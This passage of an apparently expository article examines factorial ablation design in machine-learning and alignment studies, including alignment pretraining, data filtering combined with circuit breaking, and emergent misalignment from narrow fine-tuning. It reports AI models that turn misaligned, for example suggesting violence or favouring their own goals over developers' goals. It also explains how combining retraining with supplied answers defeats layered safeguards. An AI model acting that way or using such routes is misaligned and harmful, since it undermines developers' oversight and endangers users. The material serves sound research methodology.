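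Adding only the gate to the baseline lowered loss by 0.019 nats in the seed-0 runs, about as much as the average gain from extra normalisation. Across the 16 combinations, the gate's average effect was +0.0018 nats, indistinguishable from zero. A developer would have adopted the gate based on the baseline test alone but dropped it based on the average alone.

Taken together, the gate's two-way interactions give little support to the obvious explanation that other changes make it redundant. Its positive interaction with Muon seems to fit, but its negative interactions with experts and normalisation nearly cancel that effect. If there were only main effects and two-way interactions, adding the gate to the baseline would produce a change of about +0.001, based on the seed-0 figures, but the observed change was −0.019. The gap is about four times its standard error, given the noise that Sengupta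 estimates from repeated runs.

So either the baseline run at that seed was unusual, or some interactions among three or more changes are too large to ignore. The design relies on those interactions being small, so if they aren't, the other contrasts are also somewhat less reliable. Sengupta doesn't make this calculation but does say that it's impossible to tell from the data which change reduces the gate's benefit.

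The 16 untrained combinations would help to decide. They include the unmodified baseline and all five models with exactly one change removed from the full set, which an ordinary ablation study would train first. Sengupta points out that without them, the gate's near-zero average can't show whether removing the gate from the full model would help. Training these combinations would separate every aliased pair, but it would double the number of runs.

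### Two estimates of the noise

Training runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different losses. Running each combination once gives no direct measure of this noise, because a model with 16 coefficients fits 16 results perfectly, leaving no residuals to estimate it from.

Sengupta first estimated the noise with Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero, so that the typical size of the small ones reflects noise. The method discards the largest contrasts and multiplies the median size of the rest by 1.5, which gave a standard error of 0.0102 nats for a contrast. In a 16-run design, this is half the standard deviation of a single run, so the estimated standard deviation of a run was about 0.020 nats.

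Repeated runs gave a much smaller noise estimate, 0.0036, based on five runs of the model with only the hybrid and the differences between the two runs of each of the other 15 combinations. Lenth's method had overestimated the noise nearly sixfold because many of the small effects were real. With Lenth's estimate, only the experts, Muon and the hybrid had effects distinguishable from zero. With the estimate from repeated runs, the margin for a two-seed average is ±0.0043 nats, and the effects of normalisation and the six interactions in the table all exceed it.

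The margin assumes that every combination is equally noisy, and two runs per combination are too few to check this. It also assumes independent errors, but all models with the same seed saw identical batches of text, so an odd batch could have pushed many of them in the same direction. The interaction contrasts from the two seeds have a correlation of 0.94, but repeating the runs with a second seed doesn't remove aliasing. If the contrast for the gate and Muon really comes from SEH, it will do so with every seed.

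### Switches that change more than one thing

The expert layers produced the largest gain, but they also tripled the model's size. A model with experts has about 161 million parameters but uses only about 52 million for any one token. The 0.098-nat gain may therefore come from the choice among experts, the extra capacity, or both. A control could keep all 32 experts but assign tokens to them by a fixed arbitrary rule. If most of the gain remained, capacity would be the better explanation.

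The other switches also change more than one thing. To offset the gate's parameters, Sengupta narrowed the feed-forward layers from 1,408 units to 1,240, so G tests whether a gate is a better use of those parameters. A gate added without narrowing those layers might have helped. Muon used a learning rate of 0.016, against 0.002 for the usual optimiser. The hybrid also removed the position signals from the two remaining attention layers. Each optimiser kept the same learning rate for all the architectures, so some of the overlap between Muon and the hybrid could be due to poor tuning.

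A factorial design can estimate the effect of flipping a switch that changes two things at once, but it can't separate their individual effects, even with balanced combinations. Alignment experiments are prone to the same problem, for example when the chat template (the formatting around each message) changes along with the component under study.

Factors can also overlap because they use the same program. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, gave a coding agent four aids for writing simulator input files. R is a search tool for the documentation, and M is a short cheat sheet. S checks the files whenever the agent tries to finish and makes the agent continue if they are invalid, while X lets the agent request the same check earlier. Both S and X run a program called xmllint. With S on, the agent still gets xmllint's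 feedback when X is off, so the average effect of X understates how much the check helps an agent that has no other access to it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of X is partly conflated with S.

This overlap would normally show up as an interaction between S and X. But Ho and colleagues ran eight of the 16 combinations in a resolution IV design that cannot separate the SX interaction from the RM interaction. Their scores on the easier set of tasks give a combined contrast of only about +0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both interactions could be negligible, or they could be larger and cancel each other out.

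The same limit affects their reason for using a factorial design, which was that changes such as R and S might help only in combination. From the eight cells they could tell that some pair interacts, but they couldn't tell which pair without further runs, because the RS interaction is mixed with XM. The design does keep the main effects separate from two-way interactions, which was its main purpose.

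### Faults that look like results

During development, Sengupta got a very low loss that turned out to be false. A fault in the normalisation code let a position use information from the next token, so the model had access to part of the answer.

The fault appeared only at a particular width of the data, and tests on smaller models had missed it. To expose it, Sengupta altered later tokens, at both odd and even positions, and checked whether earlier predictions changed, which they should not. The final results come from runs made after two faults were fixed: this one and another in which the code that chose the experts could produce invalid gradients.

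A leak that affects every model equally mostly distorts the absolute scores. One that affects only some combinations is worse, because it will look like a main effect or an interaction and will recur with every new seed. Researchers running any factorial study therefore need to check in each cell that the system is working as described.

Ho and colleagues had the opposite problem: some components were nominally active but had no effect. In their early runs, a configuration error kept the check at the end from loading, although the records listed it as active. They fixed this before the published runs. They also once supplied the cheat sheet as a tool that the agent could consult, but the agent never called it. Ablating the tool would have correctly shown that the tool had no effect, but this would have been misleading about the information in it. Once they placed the cheat sheet permanently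 in the agent's instructions, it could affect the results.

### From loss to refusal rates

Sengupta measured loss precisely by averaging it over more than ten million held-out tokens. An alignment outcome is often yes or no for each prompt, such as whether the model refused, and the same design then needs many more observations than researchers might expect.

Take two components and four cells, with $n$ independent prompts in each and a refusal rate near $p$ throughout. The rate measured in one cell has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The interaction adds and subtracts four such rates, so its variance is four times as large. The main effect is half of a similar sum, which halves the standard error:

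$$SE_{\text{interaction}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad SE_{\text{main}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, these standard errors are 0.10 and 0.05. A 95% interval for the interaction then extends about 20 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a study with 400 prompts in total can detect only a very large interaction. Halving the interaction, as Sengupta does, doesn't help, because it halves the true size along with the standard error. Most studies use the same prompts in every cell, which usually reduces the error somewhat because differences between prompts cancel.

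Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which makes them even harder to detect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers an interaction that is half the size of a main effect and has twice the standard error. Its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's, so matching that ratio takes $4^2 = 16$ times the data. For refusal rates near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 20 points takes about 49 prompts per cell. For an interaction of 10 points, the same chance takes about 784.

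A study with only enough data to detect the main effect has about a 10% chance of detecting that interaction. Gelman adds that the estimates that reach significance in such a study will be, on average, more than three times too large. A small factorial ablation that reports one striking interaction therefore deserves some suspicion.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed effect sizes, though. Gelman notes that a treatment with an effect of 40 in one group and 0 in another has an interaction twice as large as its main effect, so both need the same amount of data to detect. Strong redundancy between two safety components follows this pattern, so a fairly small study can find it.

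Larger designs also don't need more prompts in total to estimate a main effect with the same precision. Every cell contributes to every contrast, so 25 prompts in each of 16 cells estimate a main effect as precisely as 100 prompts in each of four.

### More prompts and more training runs

These formulas account only for random variation in which prompts and answers a researcher samples. When each cell is a separately trained model, results also vary randomly between training runs, and adding prompts can't reduce that variation.

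Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small chat models on ordinary question-and-answer data five times per setting, changing only the random seed. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap probably came from randomness in the answers, but a researcher with one run per cell could easily mistake a similar gap for the effect of a component.

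*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three training recipes. The refusal rate for political requests differed by up to 4.1 percentage points between seeds, and the rate of wrongful refusals of harmless requests by up to 8.0. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the sampling error on a 1,000-item benchmark was ±3.4 points, but the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, so reporting only the sampling error would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

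If $R$ is the number of training runs per cell and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of a 2×2 interaction becomes

$$SE_{\text{interaction}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

where $n$ is now the number of prompts per run, drawn afresh each time. The table assumes a refusal rate of 50% and an invented $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ of 0.03.

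| Training runs per cell | Prompts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.037 |

With one run per cell, the error can never fall below 0.06, however many prompts the researcher adds. Ten runs with 100 prompts each give a much smaller error than one run with 10,000 prompts. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore treats the training run as the unit of replication. Saved copies from different stages of the same run count as repeated measurements of that run, because they share its chance variation.

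Researchers can estimate the sources of variation separately if they plan for it. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to act in small grid worlds, trained two architectures on the same 30 seeds and tested them on the same maps. Its statistical model separates real differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, maps that suit particular seeds, and the randomness of a single attempt. Alignment researchers could use the same statistical model, with prompts in place of maps, to decide whether to spend additional money on prompts or on training.

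When researchers instead ablate parts of one finished network, every cell has the same trained weights. Variation between training runs therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and using more prompts improves the estimate. A network trained from another seed might still depend on the same components to a different degree.

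## Pretraining data and later safety training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. During post-training, developers train it to act as an assistant and to decline harmful requests. Either stage could shape how safely the model behaves, and the effect of one may depend on the other. Testing this is expensive, at about $35,000 per model according to *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026).

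Their question was whether models behave worse because they have read so much about AI systems behaving badly. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. Another 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents followed, a stage called midtraining. Tice and colleagues varied three ingredients:

- Filtering: a keyword list removed most text about AI, along with stories about hostile robots and similar beings. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.
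- Synthetic text: other language models wrote documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well (aligned text) or badly (misaligned text).
- Stage: the synthetic text, at about 1% of tokens, went in throughout pretraining and midtraining, or only during midtraining. In a third version it made up half of a short extra run of 1 billion tokens at the end.

All models then had the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

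The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misalignment rate is the share of misaligned choices, so random guessing would give 50%. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts about AI safety. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching synthetic documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new scenarios.

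### A grid with one corner missing

Without synthetic text there is no stage to vary, so the three ingredients have 14 combinations, of which Tice and colleagues trained 11. The table gives misalignment rates on the article questions before and after post-training, with a prompt that identifies the model as an AI.

| Synthetic text | Unfiltered, before | Unfiltered, after | Filtered, before | Filtered, after |
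|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 2.3% | 17.5% |
| Aligned, extra run at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 2.8% | 14.5% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | not trained | not trained |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | not trained | not trained |
| Misaligned, extra run at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | not trained | not trained |

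Aligned text had the largest effect. Before post-training, adding it throughout cut the rate from 45% to 9%, while filtering alone cut it to 31%. The gain carried over to the textbook questions, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding misaligned text throughout raised the rate by six points on the article questions but made no difference on the textbook ones.

Post-training reversed the effect of that misaligned text. The model trained on it throughout went from 6 points above the unfiltered model to 14 points below it, an interaction of about −20 points. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. This fits the results for the two models trained on the misaligned text only late, since both stayed above the unfiltered one. But the misalignment rate of the model trained on it throughout had already dropped sharply early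 in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed, and Tice and colleagues found no clear reason. With one training run per combination, something peculiar to that run could explain some of the reversal.

Before post-training, whether the effects of filtering and aligned text overlap depends on the scale used. Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 13.8 percentage points without aligned text but by only 5.0 points when aligned text was added throughout, which suggests redundancy. Measured in odds, filtering had a slightly larger effect with aligned text, cutting the odds of a misaligned choice by 57% instead of 45%. After post-training, filtering had a smaller effect with aligned text on both scales. It lowered the rate by 9.6 points and the odds by 34% without aligned text, compared with 1.8 points and 16% with it. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering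 adds too little to justify its complexity, and the results for the post-trained models support that conclusion.

All three missing cells combine filtering with misaligned text. Misaligned documents might increase misalignment more in a model trained on almost no other text about AI, or they might increase it less because the model has learned no related stories to connect them with. If the effects added up in percentage points, the filtered model with misaligned text throughout would score about 37% before post-training, but no measurement exists to check this. It is also unknown whether post-training would still reverse the effect of early misaligned text in a filtered model.

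This gap is worse than the one in Sengupta's study, which could still estimate every two-way interaction, though each estimate was mixed with a three-way interaction. Here the three missing cells are all in one corner of the design, so no calculation can recover the interaction between filtering and misaligned text. Filling two of them would have taken fairly little compute, because both could have started from saved copies of the filtered model.

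The grid also omits two useful combinations. No model was trained on both kinds of synthetic text, so the study can't show whether aligned documents cancel out misaligned ones. And no model was given the extra training run at the end with the synthetic text left out, which would have separated the effect of the documents from the effect of a little more training.

Tice and colleagues controlled for several other explanations. They replaced filtered documents with repeats of the remaining ones to keep the number of tokens the same. They asked every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders, because small models often favour the first option. They also trained filtered models on fiction about admirable AI characters, but this worked much less well than the targeted documents, so synthetic text with a positive message isn't enough by itself. Aligned text lowered average scores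 on seven general benchmarks by only two to four percentage points, so general damage is unlikely to have caused the main result.

### Timing and the system prompt

Before post-training, adding aligned text late looked best, with an extra training run at the end lowering the unfiltered model's misalignment rate to 0.9%. After post-training, which timing works best depends on the system prompt. The next table gives misalignment rates on the textbook questions for post-trained models whose earlier training included aligned text, either throughout or only in the extra run.

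| System prompt | Filtered, throughout | Filtered, late | Unfiltered, throughout | Unfiltered, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for answering only | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.126 |
| "You are an AI assistant" | 0.088 | 0.123 | 0.096 | 0.135 |
| "You are a helpful AI assistant" | 0.091 | 0.133 | 0.113 | 0.132 |
| "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" | 0.059 | 0.106 | 0.071 | 0.087 |

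For the filtered models, late addition is better with bare instructions and worse with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. The interaction between timing and prompt is

$$(0.106 - 0.059) - (0.091 - 0.128) = 0.047 + 0.037 = 0.084.$$

The order of the two models reverses, so the interaction would keep its sign on any scale. The reversal already appears with the prompt "You are an AI assistant", so the words "helpful, honest, and harmless" don't cause it. That prompt improved the model trained on aligned text throughout and made the one trained on it late worse. Perhaps long exposure tied good behaviour more firmly to the idea of being an AI assistant, but the study didn't test this.

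Tice and colleagues summarize these results by saying that adding text throughout pretraining "consistently" gives the lowest rates after post-training. If the models with misaligned text are included, this holds in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the exception is the filtered models with no system prompt. It also holds for the filtered models on average, with a rate of 0.092 when text is added throughout and 0.113 when it is added late. But that average would mislead a developer who uses a filtered model with no system prompt, which is the complaint Neyman made about main effects.

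The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.019 for the interaction of 0.084, which puts it more than four standard errors from zero. The article questions give almost the same interaction, 0.088. But those errors measure variation between question formats, not between training runs, and both sets of questions were tested on the same two models. A seed effect that made one model uniformly worse would cancel out of the calculation, but one that changed how the model responds to system prompts would not.

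The unfiltered models are a partial check, and they don't show the reversal. Their interaction is −0.014, and text added throughout is better with all four prompts. So the timing of the text may interact with the prompt only after filtering, which would be a three-way interaction, or one of the filtered models may be unusual. This contrast is also one of the most striking in a large table, and anyone who looks through dozens of rates has a good chance of finding a reversal. The reversal needs to be replicated in a new pair of filtered models before anyone builds on it.

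The "timing" factor mixes when the model read the synthetic text with how much of it there was. Models with synthetic text throughout training read about 5.5 billion tokens of it, while models given it late read 0.5 billion. A fairer test would spread 0.5 billion tokens across the whole of training.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the best time to start adding safety material depends on how people use the finished model. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and began adding safety material at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The material included harmful text rewritten with warnings, examples of refusals, and tags marking harmful passages. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% often gave the safest models. Starting at 0% was best with a search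 method that discards any continuation the model predicts would be tagged as harmful. A late start again meant less safety material in total, so this study also confounds timing with amount.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, came closer to separating the two. They periodically trained small models to become worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge, and measured how much further training on medical text it took to undo the effect. When they started these suppression steps later, they spaced them more closely to keep the number the same. Using the closer spacing from the beginning didn't reproduce the benefit of a late start. In their largest comparison, with 521 million parameters, starting 60% of the way through training required 16.0 times as much retraining as filtering alone, against 13.5 times for starting at the beginning. The early start did less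 damage to general knowledge and biology. Timing still wasn't the only difference, because they also adjusted the strength of each step to keep general performance similar.

The type of post-training may matter as much as the timing. Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, although leading developers now rely on it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes conflicting results from related work. In one study, the benefits of synthetic documents about a model's intended values persisted after reinforcement learning. In another, the effects of midtraining mostly disappeared when the model learned to reason at length.

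### Filtering combined with later safeguards

Tice and colleagues took their unfiltered model from an earlier project that did complete its grid, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wanted to keep models ignorant of an area of biology that could help someone cause harm. They were concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, so a safeguard is of little use if a small amount of retraining removes it.

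The experiment crossed three levels of data filtering (none, strict and lenient) with three levels of post-training safeguard. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The lenient filter applied the same rule during pretraining, but in the final 50 billion tokens a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it labelled harmless.

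Each model had no safeguard, circuit breaking, or an extended form of circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a small set of extra weights so that text on the sensitive subject no longer produces its usual activations, while other text still does. The extended form also disturbs the model's activations during this training to draw out the unwanted knowledge, so that the model learns to withstand such attempts. All nine combinations of pretraining data and safeguard were produced, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens.

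Whether the two protections add up depends on what the attacker does.

| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Protects | Protects | About the same |
| Examples placed before the question | Helps | Helps more | Better than filtering alone |
| Further training on the subject | Resists for longest | Fails much sooner | Perhaps slightly better than filtering |
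| The answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| Further training, then the answer supplied | Fails | Fails | Fails |

On direct questions, a floor effect leaves little room for circuit breaking to lower accuracy further once the data has been filtered. In one format, the strict filter lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, about chance for four options. The similar scores therefore don't show that the two protections are redundant.

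O'Brien and colleagues correctly call the protections complementary, but that doesn't necessarily mean they interact. Filtering protects against retraining and circuit breaking protects against supplied information, so a model with both resists either attack when it is used alone. For each of these attacks, nearly all the resistance comes from one protection.

The interaction appears when the experiment varies the attacks as its factors. A model with both protections withstands further training alone and supplied answers alone, but fails when an attacker combines them. This is probably because further training removes the circuit breaking, and the supplied text then makes up for what the model never learned. Testers who tried only one attack at a time would have judged the combined defence much stronger than it is.

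A second, smaller grid varied how strict the filter was at each stage of training. Strict filtering at both stages gave an average of 29.9% on two tests of the withheld knowledge, and the other three combinations gave between 30.4% and 31.0%. The unfiltered model scored 39.7%. Differences of about a point between single training runs are too small to interpret. This grid also lacks cells with filtering at only one stage, so it can't show whether filtering only the final 50 billion tokens would have been enough.

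O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge and harmless biology to see whether filtering had made them worse overall. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, after finding that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. As a control for the retraining attack, they trained models for the same amount on ordinary encyclopedia text. Filtered models learned nothing about the sensitive subject from this text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same training, so even retraining with no bad intent could remove that protection.

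### Removing data and removing a part

Circuit breaking leaves most of what the model learned in place and blocks access to it, so unrelated training can bring the knowledge back. A model trained on filtered data has much less of that knowledge to recover. In this respect, circuit breaking is closer to ablating part of a finished network than to ablating training data.

A model trained without certain documents may still learn the same facts from documents the filter missed, or infer them from related subjects. Its attention heads may also learn different functions, so it may differ from the original model by more than one missing component. If the behaviour survives, the documents could still be its main source in the original model, because the new model may have learned it another way. Ablating a head in the original model tests only whether that network, as already trained, relies on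 the head.

Filtering also changes more than the amount of text about AI. The filtered pretraining data in *Alignment Pretraining* had 453.5 billion unique tokens, and repeats made up the other 46.5 billion, so the filtered model was trained on some documents twice. The keyword list was deliberately broad and also removed a lot of ordinary writing on software, science and the military. For example, it removed a podcast transcript that was largely an advertisement for a networking course, because the guest later mentioned conflict between intelligent species. Some of the 14-point gain from filtering could come from these changes.

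O'Brien and colleagues partly corrected for the change of topic. They replaced the documents that their lenient filter removed from the final 50 billion tokens with others that the term list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text similar. Neither project trained a model with a random 9% of its documents removed and replaced by repeats. Training one would be the closest equivalent of a control ablation and would show how much of the effect comes from removing and repeating documents of any kind.

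In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, which has about a billion parameters, a standard suppression method applied after pretraining raised the amount of retraining needed for recovery to 1.5 times that of filtering alone. Suppression during pretraining, using the same amount of medical text, raised it to 20 times. The two methods work differently, though, so the gap isn't due to timing alone. The absolute amounts were also small, since every model recovered after retraining on no more than about 2 million tokens.

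Data ablations probably work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic or generally harmful text has sometimes left models easier to manipulate, whereas filtering out technical knowledge worked well. They suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests can develop without any particular knowledge. Tice and colleagues' results fit this idea, since removing text about AI improved alignment much less than adding examples of good conduct did. A developer who removes a body of text and sees little change in refusals learns that the text wasn't necessary for them, but still doesn't know where they come from.

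## Misalignment that spreads from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it one task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. They found that the model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment, and researchers have since produced it with bad medical, financial and sports advice. The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure, about 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

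A fine-tuning run combines a topic, a kind of request, good or bad answers, a format and a method for updating the weights. Any of these could determine how far the misbehaviour spreads.

### Topic and task

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). Each of the 12 combinations has two datasets, one with good answers and one with harmful answers to the same prompts, for a total of 24. For instance, a harmful summary turns a warning about holding too much of an employer's stock into a recommendation to do so.

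They fine-tuned three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B) on each harmful dataset and tested the fine-tuned models on all 12 combinations. Another model scored every response, and a response counted as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent. The next table gives the misalignment rate for two of the models by training task, averaged over the three training topics and all 12 test combinations.

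| Training task | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 69.4% | 62.7% |
| Advice | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| Critique | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Summarising | 22.7% | 24.2% |

The order of the tasks is the same for both models. The training topic made much less difference than the task. Part of the gap for summarising may come from the data, because Askin and colleagues accepted milder harmful answers for that task than for the other three.

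Askin and colleagues' main claim is that, in all three models, the misbehaviour spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training task than to prompts that shared the training topic. In factorial terms, this compares the interaction between training task and test task with the interaction between training topic and test topic. They present the pattern as grids of rates and don't estimate either interaction, so readers can see which is larger but not by how much. They also ran each combination with only one seed, though the agreement between three models from different developers is some reassurance that the pattern isn't an accident of one run.

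Askin and colleagues got clearer numbers from an artificial version of the experiment. They trained a small model from scratch on invented sequences, where a topic determines which steps appear and a task is a rule for choosing which steps to return. Each rule has two versions, such as returning the first step or the last, and they arbitrarily labelled one version misaligned. Fine-tuning on the misaligned version of one rule, in one topic, raised the use of that version by 37 percentage points on average across ten topics. Use of the misaligned version rose by similar amounts for two other rules that also choose steps by position (41 and 34 points), but by only 0 to 5 points for five rules that work differently. Misalignment therefore seems to spread between tasks that share computations.

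The artificial model also made it possible to vary the pretraining data, which is rarely affordable with a full-sized model. When the share of misaligned examples in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, the rate of misalignment on other combinations stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest rule but rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest. An experiment on the easiest rule alone would have suggested that the pretraining data didn't matter.

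### Teacher and text

Fine-tuning on harmful answers changes two things at once, because the answers are both the model's input text and its training signal. Askin and colleagues separated the two with distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. The teacher can compute these probabilities for text that another model wrote.

The experiment crossed two teachers with two sources of answers while keeping the prompts fixed. One teacher had learned harmful medical tutoring and the other harmful sports summaries. The table gives the student's misalignment rate for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four test combinations.

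| Teacher | Answers from the medical tutoring model | Answers from the sports summarising model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summarising | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher changed the student's misalignment rate by about 38 points on average, while changing who wrote the answers changed it by about one, with an interaction of about 5 points. The prompts mattered much more than who wrote the answers. In Llama, distilling on maths problems instead of general prompts cut the student's rate from 71.5% to about 30%, still well above the original model's 6.7%. Developers who checked the maths data for harmful content would find little wrong with it, even though training on it made the student more misaligned.

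One result from these students doesn't fit well with the rule that task matters more than topic. Students of the medical tutoring teacher gave misaligned answers to about 75% of medical advice prompts, which share the topic, but only 45% of finance tutoring prompts, which share the task. Advice and tutoring are similar tasks, since both can involve telling the user directly what to do. Advice prompts may also leave more room for a harmful answer. Separating the effect of a match from how easily the prompts produce misbehaviour requires the full grid, not just two test cells.

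### Good answers to the same prompts

If a model becomes more harmful after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the cause may be the bad answers, training on medical questions regardless of the answers, or further training of any kind weakening the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which harmless fine-tuning alone increased harmful responses by 6.5% in some models. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original can't rule out this effect, because the original had no fine-tuning.

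A better control is a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers. If the settings and random seed are also the same, the two copies differ only in the answers they learned from. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built such controls for 12 of the 13 datasets in their benchmark and found that the control models' scores hardly changed. Many of their test prompts ask for harmful content outright, but the prompts by themselves did not cause the high scores, because the control models would then have scored high too.

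They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each kind of misbehaviour $b$, they compared the rate in the fine-tuned model, $r_b(M')$, with the rate in the original, $r_b(M)$:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

The shift is the increase in a rate divided by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as much as a rise from 0% to 50%. This choice of scale matters most for deception, where the original models already had rates of 46% to 70%. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Each combination was trained only once, with the same seed as the control, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with another seed.

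Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, used good-answer controls in a factorial design that varied the training code (insecure or secure), the fine-tuning method (full or low-rank adaptation), and the version of Qwen2.5-32B (before or after its developers trained it to follow instructions). Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

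| Starting model | Insecure minus secure, LoRA | Insecure minus secure, full fine-tuning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained | +3.31 points | +0.16 points | 3.15 points |
| Before instruction training | +1.41 points | −0.03 points | 1.44 points |

Bad answers had a detectable effect only under LoRA, where the confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero. The intervals for full fine-tuning both include zero. Full fine-tuning can still cause misalignment, though. Training on bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of about 22%, against about 1% with good medical answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model can't easily learn insecure coding as a separate skill through a small set of added weights, so training draws on a broader tendency to misbehave that the model already had. When every weight can change, they suggest, the model can learn the narrow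 skill directly. This fits their finding that LoRA with fewer added weights produced more misalignment, but that pattern appeared only in the 32-billion-parameter model, not in the 7- or 14-billion versions.

Training on good answers can also make a model misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions from an archive of question-and-answer websites, using either the most upvoted answer or the most downvoted one. Both sets produced broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers produced more. Without the upvoted answers for comparison, a researcher would have attributed the whole effect to bad chemistry. The effect of the bad answers is the difference in misalignment between the two models, which can be much smaller than the increase over the original model.

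The two sets of answers also need to match in other respects. Askin and colleagues asked for harmful answers in a confident, professional tone, and for good answers that were cautious and referred the user to experts where appropriate. Comparing the two sets would therefore confound the effect of harmful content with the effect of a confident tone. A third set of answers, correct and confident, would separate these effects.

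### The same content in another format

Fine-tuning on insecure code usually causes weaker emergent misalignment than fine-tuning on bad advice. The difference could come from the content or the format, since code datasets consist of programming tasks and advice datasets consist of conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting three datasets in the other format. Bad medical advice became functions that return the same advice, and answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, became functions that return the same answers. Insecure code became conversations in which the assistant recommends the code.

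The advice format produced much more misalignment than the code format. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets tested. A developer's findings from a dataset of bad advice may therefore not apply to the same facts in a different format.

I doubt that the content stayed entirely the same, though. In the advice version of the insecure code, the assistant supplies a careless pattern for checking web addresses and dismisses the fix as unnecessary fussiness, whereas the code version contains the flaw without comment. The advice version is therefore both more conversational and more openly harmful, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. A conversational version that recommends the flawed pattern without defending it would help separate them.

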